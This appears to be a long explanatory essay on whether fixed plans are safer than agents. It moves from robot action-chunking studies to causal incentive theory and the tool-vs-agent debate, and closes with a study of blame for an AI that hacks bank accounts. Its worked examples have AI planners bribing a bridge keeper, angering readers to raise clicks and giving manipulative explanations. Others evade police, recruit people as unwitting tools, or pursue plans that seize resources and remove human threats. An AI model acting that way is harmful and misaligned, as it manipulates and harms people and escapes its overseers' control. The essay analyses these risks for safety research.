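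Outdated plans do more harm in fast-moving tasks. *Leave No Observation Behind* (2025) used a simulated benchmark called Kinetix, in which success dropped as blocks got longer or the network took longer to respond. Slightly correcting each movement based on the newest observation prevented most of this drop. With a delay of four time steps, the corrections raised success by nearly 35% compared with switching to each new block as it arrived. A robot that corrects every movement, even slightly, is no longer executing a fixed plan.

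In other experiments, robots did worse when they looked more often. *PACE* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated two-armed robot on 50 tasks, with 900 attempts at each. It succeeded 48.8% of the time when it looked after every 5 movements, 57.8% after every 25 and 53.4% after every 50. On one task, putting away bottles, the rates were 0.3%, 79.3% and 70.8%. In *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026), the success rate was 16.0% when the robot carried out two movements from each block of sixteen before looking again, and 40.0% when it carried out fifteen.

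Thinking time can't explain this, because a simulator usually pauses while the network computes. *Vision-Predictor-Action* suggests that because the network starts from fresh random noise each time it plans, the robot may switch between several good ways of making the same movement and complete none of them. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) likewise warns that short blocks cause jerky switching, while long ones make a robot slow to respond to new information.

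Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, propose a deeper explanation. Most of these robots see only the latest one or two frames of video. The people they imitate remember what they were doing, and their next movement often depends on that memory. For example, someone demonstrating a task may pause for a second, but a robot with almost no memory can't tell from the latest frames how long it has been pausing. It doesn't need to remember this once it has committed to a block that includes both the pause and the next movement.

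To test this, Zeng and colleagues trained robots in four simulated tasks on demonstrations by two kinds of automated expert. One kind chose each movement from the current scene alone, while the other also used what had happened earlier. The robots saw two frames, predicted 15 movements and carried out a block of 1 to 15 of them before looking again. Robots trained on the memoryless experts generally did best when they looked after every movement, and did worse as the blocks got longer. Longer blocks helped mainly when the expert had used memory and the robot had too little. When the researchers gave robots a long enough memory, longer blocks lost their advantage and the robots that looked most often did best.

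A rival explanation is that small mistakes take a robot into situations that its training didn't cover, where it makes more mistakes, so making fewer separate decisions reduces the risk. On a furniture-assembly task, Zeng and colleagues used extra training to reduce such errors and found that this affected the best block length much less than changing the expert did. The question remains open, because earlier work by Zhang and others found that long blocks helped even when the expert was memoryless. Zeng and colleagues attributed that result to a small training set or to an expert that often failed.

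If Zeng and colleagues are right, a fixed plan can serve as a kind of memory, preserving a choice after the system that made it can no longer reconstruct it. The sprinkler timetable likewise preserves the results of Sunday's reasoning for a timer that can't reason.

This benefit has limits. *When to Switch* (2026) describes a method for making longer blocks work. Its average success rates were 30.5%, 34.4% and 33.0% with 5, 10 and 20 movements per look. With 40, it did slightly worse than an ordinary robot, probably because errors built up between looks. The best interval can also change during a single task. Nie and colleagues had their robot look again when its planned movement slowed down, since people tend to slow down before they grasp or release something. In one attempt at placing a shoe, the intervals ranged from 14 to 37 movements. The method raised the success rate to 64.2% in simulation,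 and from 50.7% with full blocks to 70.4% on real robots.

However, a robot can look often without revising its rule. Most of these robots have frozen networks, so one that looks after every movement and responds quickly to a nudged cup might still not cope if someone crossed the wires to its motors. Unless its training had prepared it for that, it could see its arm going the wrong way and keep sending the same command, as the thermostat does with the heater that cools. Perseverance's drivers would not see the problem until the drive was over, but they could send different commands the next day.

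## A delivery plan and a bridge keeper: what fixing the plan does for safety

Perseverance's planners only had to allow for sand and rock. Many plans on Earth depend on what people do, and a planner can try to influence that behavior even if it has no control over the plan once execution begins.

Suppose a program at a haulage firm writes orders for a driverless truck, which follows them exactly. The short route crosses a bridge whose keeper leaves it open with probability 0.5, or 0.95 if someone pays. A detour avoids the bridge and succeeds with probability 0.8. The program scores each plan only by the chance that the goods arrive.

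| Plan | Payment works | Payment has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cross without paying | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pay, then cross | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Take the detour | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The program writes "pay, then cross". If it were given the information that payment had no effect, it would write "detour" instead, so it passes the causal test for agency.

Now suppose that after the program has sent the plan, a new keeper takes over who pockets the money but isn't influenced by it. The truck still delivers the payment, and it arrives at its destination with probability 0.5. No step of its journey responds to the keeper, so by the causal test the truck is not an agent as it carries out the plan. But the program chose the payment for its expected effect on the keeper, and the firm has still paid a bribe.

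### Control without response

In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues define two kinds of incentive that differ in this example. They start from a causal graph with a single decision and ask what every best policy would do.

The first is an *instrumental control incentive*, which exists when a decision-maker can gain by influencing some variable. Let *U* be whether the truck arrives and *X* whether the bridge is open. Let *X*(*d*) be the state the bridge would be in under some other plan *d*. There is a control incentive on the bridge if, for every best policy,

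E[*U*(*X*(*d*))] ≠ E[*U*]

The left-hand side is the probability of arriving if the bridge is in the state it would have been in under *d*, but everything else happens as it does under the best plan. The best plan is to pay and cross, which succeeds with probability 0.95. If *d* is crossing without paying, the bridge is open only half the time while the truck still drives up to it, so the left-hand side is 0.5. The difference of 0.45 is the part of the plan's success that comes from influencing the keeper. If payment has no effect, the best plan is the detour, so both sides are 0.8 and the incentive disappears.

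The second is a *response incentive*, which exists on a variable if, under every best policy, changing that variable while keeping the policy the same would change the decision. This requires a path in the graph from the variable to the decision. The keeper opens or closes the bridge after the program has written the plan, so there is no such path. The program therefore has no incentive to respond to the keeper's behaviour on the day, although it does have an incentive to control it.

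A fixed plan can still depend on facts available before planning. Suppose three keepers in ten ignore payments, and the program has no information about who will be on duty. Paying and crossing then succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815, slightly better than the detour's 0.8. If the program gets the duty roster, it can pay the keepers who take bribes and take the detour when one of the others is on duty, which raises its success rate to 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.905. This improvement gives the program an incentive to respond to who is on duty.

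Such information can also arrive indirectly. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a university predicts applicants' grades from the high schools they attended. Race affects which school a student attends, so the most accurate predictor responds to race without receiving it as an input. Removing the school from the inputs removes the incentive to respond to race. Without the roster, the truck planner would likewise stop responding to who is on duty, but it would go back to bribing every keeper.

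A plan can also do harm without a control incentive. The detour might wake a village every night, even though the program gains nothing from waking anyone. The definition excludes such side effects by design.

### Which clicks did the planner learn from?

Changing how a planner scores its plans can remove a control incentive. Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding the recommendation systems described earlier for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. In their graph, no path from the recommendation to the reward then passes through the user's changed opinions. The system still has an incentive to offer posts that people like.

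This invented example shows why Kenton and colleagues thought the source of the predictions matters. Suppose a program makes a fixed plan each evening by choosing two posts for the next day's feed. Readers click on the first post 40% of the time, whether it is calm or angry. The second post is about either gardening or politics. Readers click on the gardening post 45% of the time. They click on the political post 30% of the time after a calm post, but 60% after an angry one.

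If the program is rewarded for actual clicks, it does best with an angry post followed by a political one, which gets 1.00 clicks on average, compared with 0.85 for an angry post followed by a gardening one. The program therefore makes readers angry because anger produces clicks.

Now suppose the program is rewarded for predicted clicks, and the designers measured how often people click on each post when it appears by itself. The predicted rate for the political post is 30%, so the program chooses the gardening post and has no incentive to prefer an angry opening.

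But suppose the designers took the rates from old logs, in which 80% of political posts came after an angry one. The predicted rate for politics is then 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 54%, and the program chooses politics. If angry posts had left readers calm, the rate in the logs would have been 30% and the program would have chosen gardening. So the program's plan depends on how posts change people's moods, even though its reward involves neither moods nor actual clicks.

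Everitt and colleagues had warned that the model must predict what the original user would click on, and suggested training it on posts offered individually. Kenton and colleagues pointed out that the same graph fits both ways of training the model. They concluded that this kind of analysis is reliable only if the rules for everything except the decisions are independent of one another.

They also say that a system trained on past clicks can be seen as influencing people in a goal-directed way. That seems slightly too strong for the example above, because the program gains nothing by putting an angry post first. But if its model also accounted for the order of the posts, the model would predict a 60% rate for politics after anger, and the program would start making readers angry again.

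The haulage firm could try the same remedy by testing plans in a simulation where the keeper ignores money. The program would then choose the detour, and the share of deliveries that arrive would fall by 15 percentage points. But if the firm used old trips to estimate how often the simulated bridge is open, and its drivers had paid on 80% of those trips, the estimate would be 86%. The program would then send trucks across without paying, and half of them would fail to arrive.

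### Tools that only suggest

The idea that planning is safer than acting is older than these definitions. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell criticised the institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". Karnofsky's main example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another.

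In Karnofsky's description, both a tool and an agent calculate which action would do best by some measure, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it along with its likely consequences and some alternatives. Karnofsky argued that a tool has no reason to deceive anyone, because neither the calculating step nor the displaying step is an instruction to maximise anything in the world.

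A tool of this kind would show the haulage firm's manager the bribe, its 95% success rate and the detour. The manager could refuse to pay. The safety depends on the manager reading the plan and being willing to reject it, so it would largely disappear if the firm connected the tool's output directly to the truck.

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, answered that displaying a plan is much harder than it sounds. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a move, its full reason is a tree of billions of positions. No one can read that, so a program needs a standard for choosing what to show. If the standard is how good the outcome will be, a false explanation may score best. If the standard is how accurate the user's beliefs will be, that can go wrong too. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease,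 and the program replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient then commits suicide, which makes the prediction accurate and ends the disease at no expense.

In that example, the explanation is itself the first step of a plan that works by influencing its reader, as the bribe influences the keeper. Karnofsky's argument is strongest when the program chooses a plan first and then describes it by a simple, fixed method, as a mapping program does. It is weaker for a plan that people can't check, such as a DNA sequence that supposedly produces a cure for cancer. Yudkowsky also doubted that developers would keep people involved, since cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs place orders without human approval. But he admitted that he had made little progress in stating precisely what human approval of a machine's suggestion adds.

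Karnofsky had thought the distinction between tools and agents might explain why so few experts were worried about AI. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, a post for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) dropped this explanation after getting to know the field. Tools could still be safer than agents.

Drexler's partial answer to the problem of manipulative explanations is to judge advice by how well it would work *if* the client accepted it. Suppose the manager approves a "bribe" 30% of the time and a "bridge fee" 90% of the time, and always approves the detour. If the manager rejects a plan, the goods stay where they are.

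| Advice | Chance that the goods arrive | Chance of arrival if the manager accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a "bribe", then cross | 0.285 | 0.95 |
| Pay a "bridge fee", then cross | 0.855 | 0.95 |
| Take the detour | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A program that maximises the first number calls the payment a bridge fee, while one that maximises the second has no reason to mislead the manager, because the wording doesn't affect the score. But it still ranks paying the keeper first. Drexler's method protects the client from manipulation, but it doesn't protect the other people the plan affects.

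For those people, Drexler relied on human oversight and on models of what people would disapprove of, which could remove plans with foreseeable bad effects. Drexler also expected competition to cause trouble, because the advice that sells best may be the most seductive.

In a later essay, Drexler proposed "open agencies", in which some AI systems generate many plans, others criticise them, and others carry out the chosen plan in small steps. Independent monitoring leads to revisions along the way, so the plans are not fixed. Even a highly capable model could fill any of the roles, because the protection comes from keeping the roles separate and the plans readable.

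Yoshua Bengio and colleagues went further in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) by proposing a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals in the world. It would develop theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities. If asked about the bridge, it would give the figures 0.5, 0.95 and 0.8 and recommend nothing. However, a one-line program that picks the largest figure would recommend the bribe, so safety also depends on what people connect to the system. Bengio and colleagues also suggested using it as a guard that estimates how likely another system's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. Such a guard could check a fixed plan in full before the first step.

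### If the danger is in the plan

Some researchers think it is a mistake to focus on agents at all. Bensinger (2023) writes in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* that "the danger is in the cognitive work" and not in some unclear property of the system that does it.

The argument uses a thought experiment about something very like a fixed plan. Someone picks a plan at random from all the plans that could be written down, with the odds depending on length. All we know about the plan is that carrying it out would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal, such as running fast simulations of whole human brains. Bensinger thinks that pressing a button to carry out this plan would very probably kill everyone. Most plans that achieve something so difficult would gather resources and remove possible threats along the way, and people are both a resource and a possible threat.

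The bridge example illustrates part of this argument. If the firm accepts any plan that succeeds at least 75% of the time, it can bribe the keeper or take the detour. If it requires 90%, only the bribe qualifies, so the firm ends up with the same plan whether an agent chooses among the acceptable plans or someone picks one at random.

The main disagreement is about how closely real planners resemble a random draw. Bensinger expects AI systems built with current methods to search for whatever works, without the values that human planners share. Drexler expects developers to select systems for bounded tasks with limited time and money, where gathering extra resources is wasteful. The bridge example can't settle this, because a bribe is the most effective plan only because the example was set up that way.

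Bensinger's thought experiment also makes the strong assumption that a fixed plan will succeed. Karnofsky, making a different point in the 2012 article, observed that complex plans usually fail without feedback loops. If a plan has 200 steps and each independently succeeds 99% of the time, the whole plan succeeds only 13% of the time. If the executor can notice each failure and retry that step once, the figure rises to 98%. So a fixed plan for a very ambitious goal would need either extraordinarily good predictions or a step that activates something else that can make corrections.

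### What a surprise is worth

The clearest safety benefit of a fixed plan is that it contains no counter-move if people respond in a way the planner did not foresee. The table compares the truck with one that carries a human fixer, who pays the keeper, tries the bridge and takes the detour if the bridge is closed.

| Change after planning | Truck that follows the plan | Truck with a fixer |
|---|---|---|
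| None | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Keeper takes the money but ignores it | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Police lock the bridge | 0 | 0.80 |

The police stop the first truck completely by locking the bridge, but they only slightly hinder the second. A real fixer might also offer the keeper more money or threaten him. Before the first truck leaves, the manager can read everything it will try to do, but nobody can list everything the fixer might do.

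This benefit depends on the program not predicting that the police will act. If it estimates more than about a 16% chance that they will lock the bridge, paying and crossing becomes worse than the detour. That leads to a more honest plan here, but a different program might send the truck at three in the morning, when no police are on duty. And if the firm's program writes a new plan every day and learns from the results, it won't fail to predict the police for long.

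The manager also needs to check whether a fixed plan relies on a person or system that can adapt to carry it out. The plan's only line could be "Hire a fixer", and the firm would then get the fixer's success rates. An order to start another AI system would have the same effect. Drexler mentions a similar worry, that a system that only answers questions could recruit people as unwitting tools.

Fixing a plan also removes responses that people would want. Everitt and colleagues note that an AI system should perhaps have an incentive to respond to its shutdown button. A truck following a fixed plan keeps going even if there is a child on the bridge or someone presses a button that only sends a message to the planning program. The firm therefore needs a brake that works on the truck itself. The truck won't act to avoid the brake unless the program predicted that someone would use it and included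 steps in the plan to stop them.

### Whom do people blame?

If the truck bribes the keeper, someone may be held responsible, and the causal test points to the program's choice. Most people don't use that test. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in Britain and the United States to judge a story where an AI system hacks into hundreds of bank accounts after a user contacts it. Participants rated how far each party caused the losses, from 0 to 100. They also rated blame, how foreseeable the outcome was to each party, and how likely the losses would have been without that party.

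In one experiment, the researchers varied how much the AI system decided for itself. In another, they split the system into a language model that worked out the steps and a tool that carried them out. The table gives the average ratings for causing the losses.

| Story | User | Whole AI system | Planning model | Executing tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | 82.0 | 62.2 | – | – |
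| User asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 50.9 | 79.5 | – | – |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48.0 | 78.1 | – | – |
| User orders the hacking, AI in two parts | 88.7 | – | 51.8 | 56.7 |
| User asks for money, AI in two parts | 25.0 | – | 68.7 | 78.4 |

Participants held the AI system more responsible than the user once it chose the means. Letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference. The haulage program resembles the system in the second row, since the firm asked for a delivery and the program chose the bribe. (The reported group sizes for this experiment add up to 162, although the researchers say they recruited 159 people.)

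When the AI system had two parts and chose the hacking itself, participants rated the tool as significantly more of a cause than the model that planned the theft, and they also blamed it more (79.3 versus 69.9). The causal test would suggest the opposite for a planner and a mere executor. Carro and Lagnado think that when both parts are the same kind of thing, people hold the one closer to the harm more responsible, as earlier research found with two humans.

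Describing the AI as two parts also halved the user's rating, from 50.9 to 25.0, though the user had made the same request. People might therefore blame a firm less if it separates its planner from its executor, even if the separation makes nobody safer. However, these ratings come from different groups of participants, and all the stories were about one bank. The model also directed the tool step by step, and the tool retrieved the passwords by itself, so people might judge a tool that followed a finished list less harshly.

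Carro and Lagnado also reversed the roles, so that an AI system told a person to hack the bank and the person did it. Participants rated the person at about 83 and the AI at about 57, although the AI had chosen both the goal and the method. If the haulage firm's truck had a human driver who paid the bribe on the program's instructions, many people would probably hold the driver more responsible than the program that generated the plan.
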